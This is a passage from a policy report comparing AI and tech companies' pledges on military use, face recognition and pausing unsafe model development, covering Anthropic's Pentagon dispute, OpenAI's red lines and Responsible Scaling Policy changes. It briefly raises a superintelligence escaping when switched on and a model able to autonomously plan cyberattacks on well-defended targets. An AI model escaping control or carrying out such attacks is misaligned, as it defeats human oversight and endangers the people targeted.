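Ghost Robotics, a rival that did not sign the pledge, had already displayed a four-legged robot carrying a rifle in October 2021, so a forecast that nobody would arm such robots would have been wrong before the pledge was made. In May 2024 the Chinese army showed a rifle-carrying robot dog, which looked like a Unitree model, during exercises in Cambodia. Unitree has denied selling to the military. If someone bought the robot elsewhere and attached the rifle, Unitree would not have broken its pledge against arming robots unless it had helped.

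### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic never promised to stay out of war. In 2024, the American military began using Claude in connection with its operations, according to an appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Anthropic's July 2025 contract extended this work.

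The fullest account of Anthropic's terms is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August in a lawsuit Anthropic had brought. Pentagon users were allowed to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and once a model was running on military systems, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down.

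In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

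Two days later, Amodei (2026) replied in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He gave a different kind of reason for each limit. He wrote that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values and that the law has not caught up with it. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

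Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because he thought current AI systems were not reliable enough to run them. He thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and he had offered to help the Pentagon improve the systems. This is a much weaker commitment than the 2018 pledge, whose signatories held that nobody should ever delegate the decision to kill to a machine. If Anthropic later decides that its models are reliable enough, it can drop the limit without contradicting anything Amodei wrote.

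The limits may also have been somewhat flexible in practice. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, stated in the lawsuit that Anthropic's leaders offered in December 2025 to consider an exception to one of the limits if officials called when they needed it. Anthropic presumably saw this as a concession, but Michael described it as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations.

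### The government's response and the courts

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. But the next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

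The designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers on 5 March that the designation applied only to using Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. He also offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition, so that troops would not lose their tools in the middle of major combat operations.

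The government's main technical argument was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company could do so, and ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the conservative America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

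Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review designations under that law. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. On 25 September it upheld the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job. One of the three judges dissented.

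Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the request to succeed because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Anthropic has won in one court and lost in another, and the second designation remains in force.

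The Pentagon began replacing Claude without waiting for the outcome. In September Michael said that about 90% of its classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. According to news reports cited in Judge Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency began using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, in the spring.

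### What OpenAI agreed to

Sam Altman announced a classified agreement for OpenAI on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. He wrote that it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that he offered no proof. The next day OpenAI published some of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a social credit system.

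The published contract terms are weaker than the red lines. They allow "all lawful purposes" and bar the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This clause forbids nothing where the law and the Pentagon's own policy do not require human control. Within days, Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that OpenAI's claims about surveillance appeared misleading at best.

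OpenAI answered that it had safeguards beyond the contract's wording. The Pentagon uses OpenAI's models through the cloud, OpenAI runs its own safety filters on them, and its security-cleared engineers stay involved. The contract also refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so OpenAI believes a later change in policy would not loosen the limits. It considers autonomous weapons impossible under the cloud arrangement because they would need a model running on the weapon itself.

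That last claim is too strong. A drone with a radio link could receive its targets from a model in a distant data centre. Still, OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a violation because it controls the filters, whereas Anthropic depended entirely on the Pentagon to follow the contract. Anthropic's prohibition was clearer, however.

### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, while the Pentagon was still using Claude. Maven had grown from a tool for analysing drone video into a targeting system run by Palantir, and it reportedly ran on Claude at the time. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes how Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

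One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Journalists citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. In June Amodei said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but he did not know whether Claude had played a part in this one (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

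Even if Claude helped to choose the school as a target, that would not show that the Pentagon had crossed Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons. Amodei had defined these as weapons that take people "out of the loop entirely". Maven proposes targets and people approve them, and Anthropic had never ruled out this kind of targeting support.

The approval may be brief, however. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Ten officers sharing the work without a break would each have had about 14 minutes per target to check the location, the age of the intelligence and who might be inside. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how many people did the checking. A limit that requires only some human involvement can remain formally in force even when there is very little of it.

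### Each pledge by its own scope

It is fairer to check which of the four uses each pledge excluded, and whether the developer avoided those uses, than to ask whether the developer "went to war". The second question makes the pledges look inconsistent.

| Pledge | Uses it excluded | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's condition, 2014, as Hassabis described it | All four | Withdrawn or crossed by December 2025. The terms are secret, so the order of events is unclear |
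| Google's list, June 2018 | Autonomous weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and probably purpose-built targeting software | Withdrawn in February 2025, after almost six years and eight months |
| Researchers' pledge, July 2018 | Autonomous weapons | Kept for over eight years by the Google signatories discussed here, though Turner disputes it |
| Robot makers' letter, October 2022 | Any weapon mounted on their general-purpose robots | Kept for about four years and two months, as far as is known |
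| OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare", in place by March 2023 | All four | Narrowed in January 2024, after at least nine months |
| Meta's licence for Llama 2, July 2023 | All four | Narrowed in November 2024, after 15 months |
| Anthropic's two limits, in its July 2025 contract | Autonomous weapons, and mass surveillance of Americans | Kept, although the Pentagon has since replaced Claude in most classified work |
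| OpenAI's red lines, February 2026 | Autonomous weapons, mass domestic surveillance and high-stakes automated decisions | Kept for nine months, as far as is known |

None of the three pledges that excluded all military use is still in force, and the two with known dates lasted less than a year and a half. All four pledges that count as kept allowed some military work. Google's list was the only narrower pledge that was not kept. It excluded weapons and some kinds of surveillance, and Google withdrew it even though it allowed most of the military work the company later took on.

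In 2026, Google agreed that the Pentagon "should not" use Gemini in certain ways. The table omits this wording because it is a recommendation to a customer rather than a promise by Google.

Classified work makes it especially hard to confirm that a commitment was kept. If a Pentagon team used a model to run an autonomous weapon, the public might not learn of it for decades, and Anthropic or Google might never learn of it. Google and OpenAI each withdrew a commitment before any known breach, and those withdrawals are much better documented because the companies edited public web pages.

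### Whether democracies need these tools

Developers who changed their minds mostly argued that democracies need AI to defend themselves. Hassabis said that people can no longer take for granted that democratic values will win. OpenAI wrote that the American military needs strong AI because its potential adversaries are adopting it. Amodei believes that using AI to defend democracies is existentially important, and that the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine are vital to that defence. His company, Anthropic, gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

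Turner accepts the premise for the sake of argument but denies that it justifies Google's contract. A company could supply AI for logistics, intelligence and missile defence while refusing to let it choose human targets on its own. His proposal contained exceptions of this kind. The need for strong defences supports those three uses far better than it supports letting AI choose human targets. It hardly supports mass surveillance of Americans, which does little to deter China or Russia.

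Defenders of the Pentagon's position reply that elected governments should decide such things. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If that is so, Anthropic's limits would hardly have restricted the military, and the dispute was about who had the authority to set them. Amodei agrees that military decisions belong to the government, but says a supplier may still decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe.

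Critics also doubt that "lawful" restrains much when the customer interprets the law. Turner cites the American strikes on boats off Venezuela, which the Pentagon considers legal and which, by his count, had killed 215 people by late June 2026. Amodei's example of purchased data supports the same point about surveillance, because the practice he objected to is already legal.

One company's refusal did not keep AI out of targeting. Palantir's Maven now runs on models from OpenAI and xAI, and Michael says its users like them better. But the refusal may have affected other companies' terms of sale. On 2 March, four days after Amodei published his complaint about purchased data, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their agreement to ban deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal information bought from commercial sources.

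## Refusing to sell face recognition

Between 2011 and 2021, Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all publicly said they were holding back some form of face recognition. Their statements are a good comparison for the military pledges because governments were again among the main customers and all the statements are now at least five years old.

Developers have kept nearly all of these commitments as worded. But most were narrower than the headlines suggested, and a start-up called Clearview AI provided American police forces with a way to search for strangers' faces anyway.

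### Checking a face and searching for one

Face recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers called a template. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar templates, so the software reports a match if the distance between two templates is small enough.

A passport gate compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport, while a police search compares a suspect's face with every photograph in a database. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, the gate would let through one impostor in a million, but a search of 3 billion photographs would produce about 3,000 false matches. Search tools usually show only the closest few matches, but even the closest may be an innocent person, particularly if the suspect is not in the database.

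Searching also lets a user identify someone without their consent. The companies' critics worried most about this use, but the companies mostly wrote their pledges in other terms, such as "general-purpose" products or "police" customers. The outcomes depend heavily on what those terms mean.

### The face search that Google withheld

In 2011 Google was openly working on face recognition. CNN's *Google making app that would identify peoples faces* quoted Hartmut Neven, a Google engineering director, as saying the company would release it "once we have acceptable privacy models in place".

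That May, Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, sounded more reluctant. According to Newser's *Google* (2011), he said building a face database would be "crossing the creepy line" and that Google was "unlikely" to do it. On 31 May he told another conference, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it." He believed it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog, which recorded his words in *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*, was skeptical of them.

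Schmidt was describing a decision and said only "unlikely", so he made no pledge to score. In December 2011 Google launched Find My Face, which suggested name tags in photos on its social network, but only for users who had opted in, which was consistent with Neven's condition. Google has apparently never released a tool that names strangers from a photograph, so the decision Schmidt described seems to have lasted fifteen years.

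He also correctly predicted that another company would not hold back: "Some company, by the way, is going to cross that line."

### "General-purpose" at Google and IBM

Google made a firmer statement in December 2018, six months after it listed the weapons and surveillance it would not build. Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, wrote that Google Cloud would hold back "general-purpose facial recognition APIs" until it had resolved some open questions about the technology and policy, the trade publication Biometric Update reported. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that Walker did not list the questions or say whether Google would refuse police and military customers.

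Nobody outside Google can therefore tell when the condition has been met. In 2019 Google Cloud began offering approved media companies software that recognises celebrities. This fell outside the pledge, because customers could not use it to look for just anyone. No general-purpose service has appeared since, so the pledge counts as kept.

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, used the same term on 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, when he told members of Congress that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" (Axios, 2020, *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*). He also wrote that IBM opposed the use of any such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. IBM also told The Verge that it would stop developing and researching the technology (Peters, 2020, *IBM will no longer offer, develop,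 or research facial recognition technology*).

Three years later, IBM won a contract to build a biometric matching platform for the British government. The contract runs for five years from 28 June 2023, according to a notice from the Home Office (2023), the ministry responsible for borders and policing. The ministry first listed the price as £65.6 million, then corrected it to £54.7 million. Officials planned to use the platform to match faces as well as fingerprints. UKAuthority lists uses at the border and in visa, asylum and passport applications. In criminal justice, it lists bail, police vetting and identifying victims.

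Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* described this as a return to the market IBM had said it was abandoning. Critics quoted in Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* argued that searching a database for a face was enough to violate the 2020 commitments. IBM answered that the platform was not for mass surveillance and could not process video, which is needed to pick faces out of a crowd.

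IBM can reasonably defend its letter to Congress on the grounds that a general-purpose product is one any customer can buy and adapt, and it built this platform for a single customer. The platform's range of uses weakens that defence, since a system that handles both asylum claims and bail has several purposes.

The comment to The Verge is much harder to defend. A company that builds a national face-matching platform is developing face recognition in the ordinary sense, even if it buys the matching software from someone else. Peters paraphrased the comment rather than quoting it, so IBM could argue that it meant only general-purpose technology. Unless the comment is read that way, IBM broke this second commitment after three years.

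### Who counts as police

On 10 June 2020, two days after IBM's pledge, Amazon announced "a one-year moratorium on police use" of its face recognition technology, which it sold as part of an image analysis service called Rekognition. It exempted groups that used the service to rescue trafficking victims and find missing children, and hoped that Congress would use the year to pass rules.

Congress did not pass rules on police use of face recognition during Amazon's original pause. In May 2021 Amazon extended the pause until further notice, according to *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*. The pause was still in force in 2026 and had lasted more than six times as long as Amazon first promised.

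The pause is less impressive in scope. In its May 2026 service terms, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, bars "police departments" from using Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations. The same terms allow "law enforcement agencies" to do so if they train their staff, leave decisions that affect someone's civil liberties to a person, tell the public how they use the system, and normally get an independent review before tracking one individual over time. AWS defines these agencies as government bodies whose main job is criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution.

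A city police department also fits that definition, but the moratorium excludes it. The conditions therefore matter mainly for agencies such as the FBI, and AWS links to an FBI statement as an example of good disclosure.

This distinction mattered in January 2024, when the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Neither Amazon nor the department would clarify whether the FBI had access to face recognition, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. The privacy group S.T.O.P. (2024) accused Amazon of breaking its moratorium. Amazon called this false, saying the moratorium had only ever applied to police departments conducting criminal investigations (Computer Weekly, *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*).

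Most people in 2020 would probably have taken "police use" to include the FBI. Amazon's announcement contained neither of the limits the company later relied on, so "narrowed" is the fairest label for the outcome. A former employee has also claimed that British police ran Amazon's technology against millions of mugshots. Amazon denies breaching the moratorium, and Biometric Update had not verified the documents behind the claim.

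Microsoft's pledge was more precise from the start. On 11 June 2020 its president, Brad Smith, said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). The pledge did not cover federal agencies or foreign police. Microsoft supplied no American police department at the time, so it lost no existing customers (Los Angeles Times, 2020, *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police*). It had, however, turned down a California police department that wanted real-time face recognition in its body cameras and patrol cars.

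In 2022 Microsoft began requiring new customers to apply before using its face recognition services, and gave existing customers a year to get approval. In 2024 it extended the police ban to Azure OpenAI, its service for selling access to OpenAI's models. According to Biometric Update, it also barred police worldwide from using that service for real-time face recognition on mobile cameras in uncontrolled settings.

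Congress has not passed the law Smith asked for, and in mid-2026 Microsoft still made customers confirm that its Face service would not be used by or for an American police department. Its documentation now refers to "strong regulation" instead of a national law. A state legislature could arguably pass such regulation, but Microsoft has not resumed sales on that basis.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) increased the data it kept on Microsoft's servers from 400 terabytes in July 2025 to almost 1,400 in January 2026, according to leaked files covered by Windows Central. ICE uses face recognition, but the files do not show what the data is or whether ICE uses Microsoft's face recognition. Even if ICE does, Microsoft could say that its refusal applies only to police departments and so does not cover ICE.

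### Meta's narrow set of uses

On 2 November 2021 Meta announced that it would shut down the system that recognised people in Facebook photos and suggested their names. It would also delete the face templates of more than a billion people (Ortutay, 2021). Earlier that year a judge had approved a $650 million settlement of a lawsuit in Illinois over the same feature.

Jerome Pesenti, Meta's vice president of artificial intelligence, had written only of limiting face recognition to "a narrow set of use cases", according to SiliconANGLE's *Following growing concern, Meta will shut down its face recognition system* (2021), though many people understood the shutdown as the end of face recognition at Meta. Meta also kept the underlying software, DeepFace. It could recreate the deleted templates from the photographs still on its servers, so deleting them protected people only as long as Meta chose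 not to do so.

Meta returned to face recognition in October 2024. It began testing the technology to compare faces in suspected scam advertisements with those of celebrities, and to let people locked out of their accounts prove who they were with a video selfie. Pesenti's post had mentioned access to locked accounts as a good use, so these tests were consistent with what Meta had said.

A feature called NameTag would let wearers of Meta's smart glasses identify the people they look at. In February 2026 Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* described an internal memo that proposed launching it in a "dynamic political environment", when privacy campaigners would be busy with other issues. Meta planned to offer it first at a conference for blind people, who would have an obvious use for it.

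By June, Meta had put code for NameTag into the glasses' phone app, which was on more than 50 million phones. *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports that Meta had added core components as early as January but had not switched the feature on. Meta removed the code the day after WIRED revealed it, and a spokesman called the work purely exploratory (*One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code*, Ars Technica, 2026). *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Meta had also insisted that the feature "does not exist".

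Meta has not yet gone against its 2021 statement, because the code is unused and so identifies nobody. A general launch of NameTag would go against it on any sensible reading of "narrow".

### Outcomes on two readings

Each company would score worse, or at least no better, if its pledge had meant what a newspaper reader might have assumed.

| Pledge | Outcome on the exact wording, 5 December 2026 | What readers might have assumed, and the outcome |
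|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, December 2018: no general-purpose face recognition API | Kept for almost eight years | Google sells no face recognition. Crossed in 2019 by celebrity recognition |
| IBM's letter, June 2020: no general-purpose software | Kept for almost six and a half years, if a platform for one government is not general-purpose | IBM has left face recognition. Crossed in June 2023 |
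| Amazon, June 2020: no police use for a year, later extended | Narrowed to police departments' criminal investigations, and kept on those terms as far as outsiders can tell | No law enforcement agency can use it. Crossed, since the terms allow some agencies to, if any has done so |
| Microsoft, June 2020: no sales to US police departments before a national law | Kept for almost six and a half years | No American law enforcement agency can use it. No crossing has come to light |
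| Meta, November 2021: no face tagging on Facebook, and only narrow uses elsewhere | Kept for five years | Meta has given up face recognition. Crossed in October 2024 |

The table leaves out IBM's comment to The Verge, which probably counts as a broken commitment. It is the only commitment here that covered face recognition without limiting it to certain kinds of product or customer.

### Clearview AI

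When Smith announced Microsoft's refusal, he warned against leaving the market to companies "not prepared to take a stance". Other companies already had much of the market, and The Independent observed in 2021 that most police departments bought face recognition from lesser-known firms.

Clearview AI, founded in 2017, was the most ambitious of them. The New York Times revealed in January 2020 that Clearview had copied more than 3 billion photographs from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and millions of other websites. A police officer could upload a picture of a stranger and get back matching photographs with links to the pages they came from, which often included the person's name. Clearview said more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its service in the previous year.

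Amazon's police customers had mostly used Rekognition to search their own photo collections, such as mugshots, while Clearview's database included people who had never been arrested. Clearview had therefore already sold police a more intrusive product months before IBM, Amazon and Microsoft made their pledges.

Nobody prominent seems to have predicted that no company would do this, and Schmidt had predicted that one would. Anyone who had forecast in May 2011, when he spoke, that every company would hold back would have been wrong by February 2016, when a Russian app, FindFace, began letting people photograph a stranger and search for them on the social network VKontakte. That forecast would have failed even if all the large companies had kept their own pledges.

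The companies that held back also made it easier for others to sell face recognition. In 2015 Google researchers published FaceNet, a highly accurate method for turning faces into templates, and other programmers soon released free versions. Facebook and Google also hosted many of the photographs that Clearview copied. Both demanded that it stop, but it had already built its database. By 2023 Clearview said it held 30 billion images and had run nearly a million searches for American police.

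Courts and regulators have restrained Clearview more than its competitors' example has. In a 2022 settlement in Illinois, the company agreed not to sell access to its database to most private companies in the United States, and not to serve police in Illinois for five years. Several European regulators have fined it. Police elsewhere can still buy access, and the US State Department has moved to buy licences for police in Colombia, according to Biometric Update.

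The large companies' restraint still made some difference. Amazon had at least one police customer to lose, a sheriff's office in Oregon, and Google and Facebook could have offered face search to billions of people who will never have a Clearview account. Smaller websites such as PimEyes sell face search to the public, but users have to seek them out and upload a photograph, whereas a person wearing Meta's glasses with NameTag would only have to look at someone.

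## Stopping when a system looks unsafe

The companies that withheld face recognition each described a particular product or customer. The most general prediction of restraint is that developers won't build any system they know to be unsafe, and will stop if they discover the danger partway through.

OpenAI briefly paused the training of advanced models twice in the second half of 2026 and delayed the release of another. By then Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Both companies have since continued developing models, although many of their employees reportedly think the strongest ones are too dangerous to release.

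### "You just don't build it"

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said at a press event in Paris on 13 June 2023 that AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Fortune, 2023). He had no doubt that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he expected this to take many years and trusted experts to keep AI safe.

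LeCun drew some of this confidence from the history of aircraft. In remarks to the BBC that TechSpot also quoted, he compared questions about the safety of human-level AI to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented turbojets yet, and engineers later made them extremely reliable. In Time's interview *Yann LeCun*, he responded to Yudkowsky's fear that a slightly faulty superintelligence would escape as soon as someone turned it on. He compared that scenario to building the first transatlantic jet and putting a thousand people on board without testing it, which he said would be stupid. Airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering.

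Engineers find many of an aircraft's faults by building prototypes and testing them. So in LeCun's example, people do build the unsafe machine and only hold back from carrying passengers in it. Like Pinker, he assumed that the tests would do little harm. The Hugging Face incident cast doubt on that assumption.

The forecast is also hard to refute. A developer that carries on can say it judged the risk acceptable, so a clear counterexample would require a developer that concluded its system was unsafe and built it anyway. Promises to stop are easier to check because some state in advance what would trigger a stop.

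### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race that left no time for precautions. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

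Companies rarely promise to concede a race to a competitor. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the rival shared its values and how close it was, and OpenAI has no obligation under the clause while it believes it is ahead.

In its February 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI still cited the clause as something that aligned its incentives with a good outcome. Its new principles of April 2026 leave the promise out, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Sam Altman had given a possible reason on his blog that month, writing that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was for nobody to have the ring. On that view, helping any single project finish first would be a mistake, however careful the project was.

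The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company has not clearly withdrawn the clause. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the condition, so the clause remains untested. The obvious candidate is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded to work on safety, but OpenAI has given no public sign that it considered applying the clause to Anthropic.

### What Anthropic said about the frontier

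Critics often say Anthropic made a different promise, that it would not advance the frontier by building models more capable than anyone else's. The closest published wording is in *Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic published in March 2023. In it, the company said it generally did not publish its research on improving models' abilities because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and had begun to offer it to the public only once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

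Those sentences describe a wish, a publishing policy and one past decision. Critics recall Dario Amodei making a stronger promise in private, telling early investors that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward, but many employees have disputed that the company promised this. Without a text from the time, this report treats the promise as a recollection and assigns it no outcome. If Amodei did make the promise, Anthropic had broken it by March 2024, when it advertised Claude 3 as better than its rivals' models on most of the standard tests.

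### A policy with a pause built in

In September 2023 Anthropic published a much more definite commitment, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under each rule, Anthropic had to pause if a model reached a stated level of capability before a stated set of safeguards was ready. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the required safeguards as those that would keep risk at an acceptable level.

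For example, if a model could help people with fairly modest resources make biological weapons, Anthropic had to block dangerous requests and answers, and guard the model's weights against theft. It called these safeguards AI Safety Level 3. It reserved Level 4 and above for much more capable models and left those levels largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what such models would need.

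Any pause lasts from when a model develops the dangerous ability until the safeguards are ready. If the safeguards are ready first, there is no pause. Anthropic avoided a pause at Level 3 by turning the safeguards on in May 2025, before it was sure that any model needed them.

The higher levels could have been far more expensive to meet. They implied that Anthropic would have to protect its models' weights from state-backed hackers, and the research organisation RAND had judged the strongest protection of this kind "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders thought models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. If they had, and the protection had taken five years to develop, the policy would have required a three-year pause.

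Level 3 is evidence that a promise to stop can change how a company behaves even if the company never stops. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with leading it to build better filters against biological misuse. But outsiders mostly remembered the promise to pause. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute summarised the policy as a pledge that if the tools exceeded Anthropic's ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

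### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what other developers do. The policy still matches dangerous capabilities to safeguards, but as a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic now sets itself goals it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and it reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

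Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Semafor. Amodei and Demis Hassabis had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

Holden Karnofsky gave a longer defence. Since his 2012 essay on tool AI, he had helped METR devise policies of this kind, joined Anthropic and led the rewrite. He is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a financial interest in the company's success.

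Karnofsky argued that a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little. Some competitors would take advantage of it, and governments might not treat it as a warning, because Anthropic could not prove the danger. Anthropic's tests of Claude's biological knowledge supported his argument. Claude passed most of the quick tests of dangerous knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models existed by the time it finished. Karnofsky feared that people would see a pause in this "grey zone" as "crying wolf".

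He also thought the promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the high thresholds, it would have to stop, at enormous cost. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the model had not, although he didn't think Anthropic had given in. This is a serious objection to any promise whose maker also decides when it applies. Another remedy would be to let outsiders decide. Version 3.0 goes part of the way by inviting outside reviewers, but it does not oblige Anthropic to stop if they find the risk too high.

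The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considered how far Anthropic had broken its promises. Other critics recalled employees assuring them that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast, and said that people had chosen jobs partly because of it. They argued that a company hasn't committed to stop if it can rewrite the rule when the rule is about to apply. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when competitors made no similar commitments. But he accepted that the company was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment.

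Critics also attacked the argument about competitors. They said a developer is cautious only if it acts cautiously, so one that keeps pace with a reckless rival is no longer the cautious developer that deserved to stay in front. Every developer can also use the same argument, and if each continues because the others will, they may all continue even though each would prefer that everyone stopped. Karnofsky denied that the industry was in this position. He believed some companies wouldn't want to stop even if the others did.

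He may be right that the old policy was a bad plan, but it was a pledge, and Anthropic withdrew it after two years and five months, before any model is known to have required a pause. A small part of the pledge remains in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that covers commitments related to competitors. Time reported that, under this appendix, the company would delay development if it judged both that it was the leader and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

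### Similar clauses at other developers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tied their promises to competitors' behaviour about a year earlier. In its first safety framework, in December 2023, OpenAI ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained "Critical" after safeguards. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical level, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. A new clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

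Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that if a model reached a warning level before the right protections were ready, it would pause development or deployment, or take extra precautions. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The same month, Meta promised to stop developing any model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe if Meta could not reduce the risk. The promise may not apply if criminals could do the same harm with an existing tool, because the model would not then "uniquely" enable it.

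Under each of these rules, a reckless competitor can loosen a careful developer's obligations. Anthropic's change therefore brought it closer to the rest of the industry, though it gave up more than the others did because it had promised more.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

When he defended version 3.0, Karnofsky predicted that no leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI slowed down less than six months later. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required,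 and described this as possibly the first time a leading developer had done so over cyber risks.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. After the Hugging Face incident, it had also paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then checked each job before restarting it.

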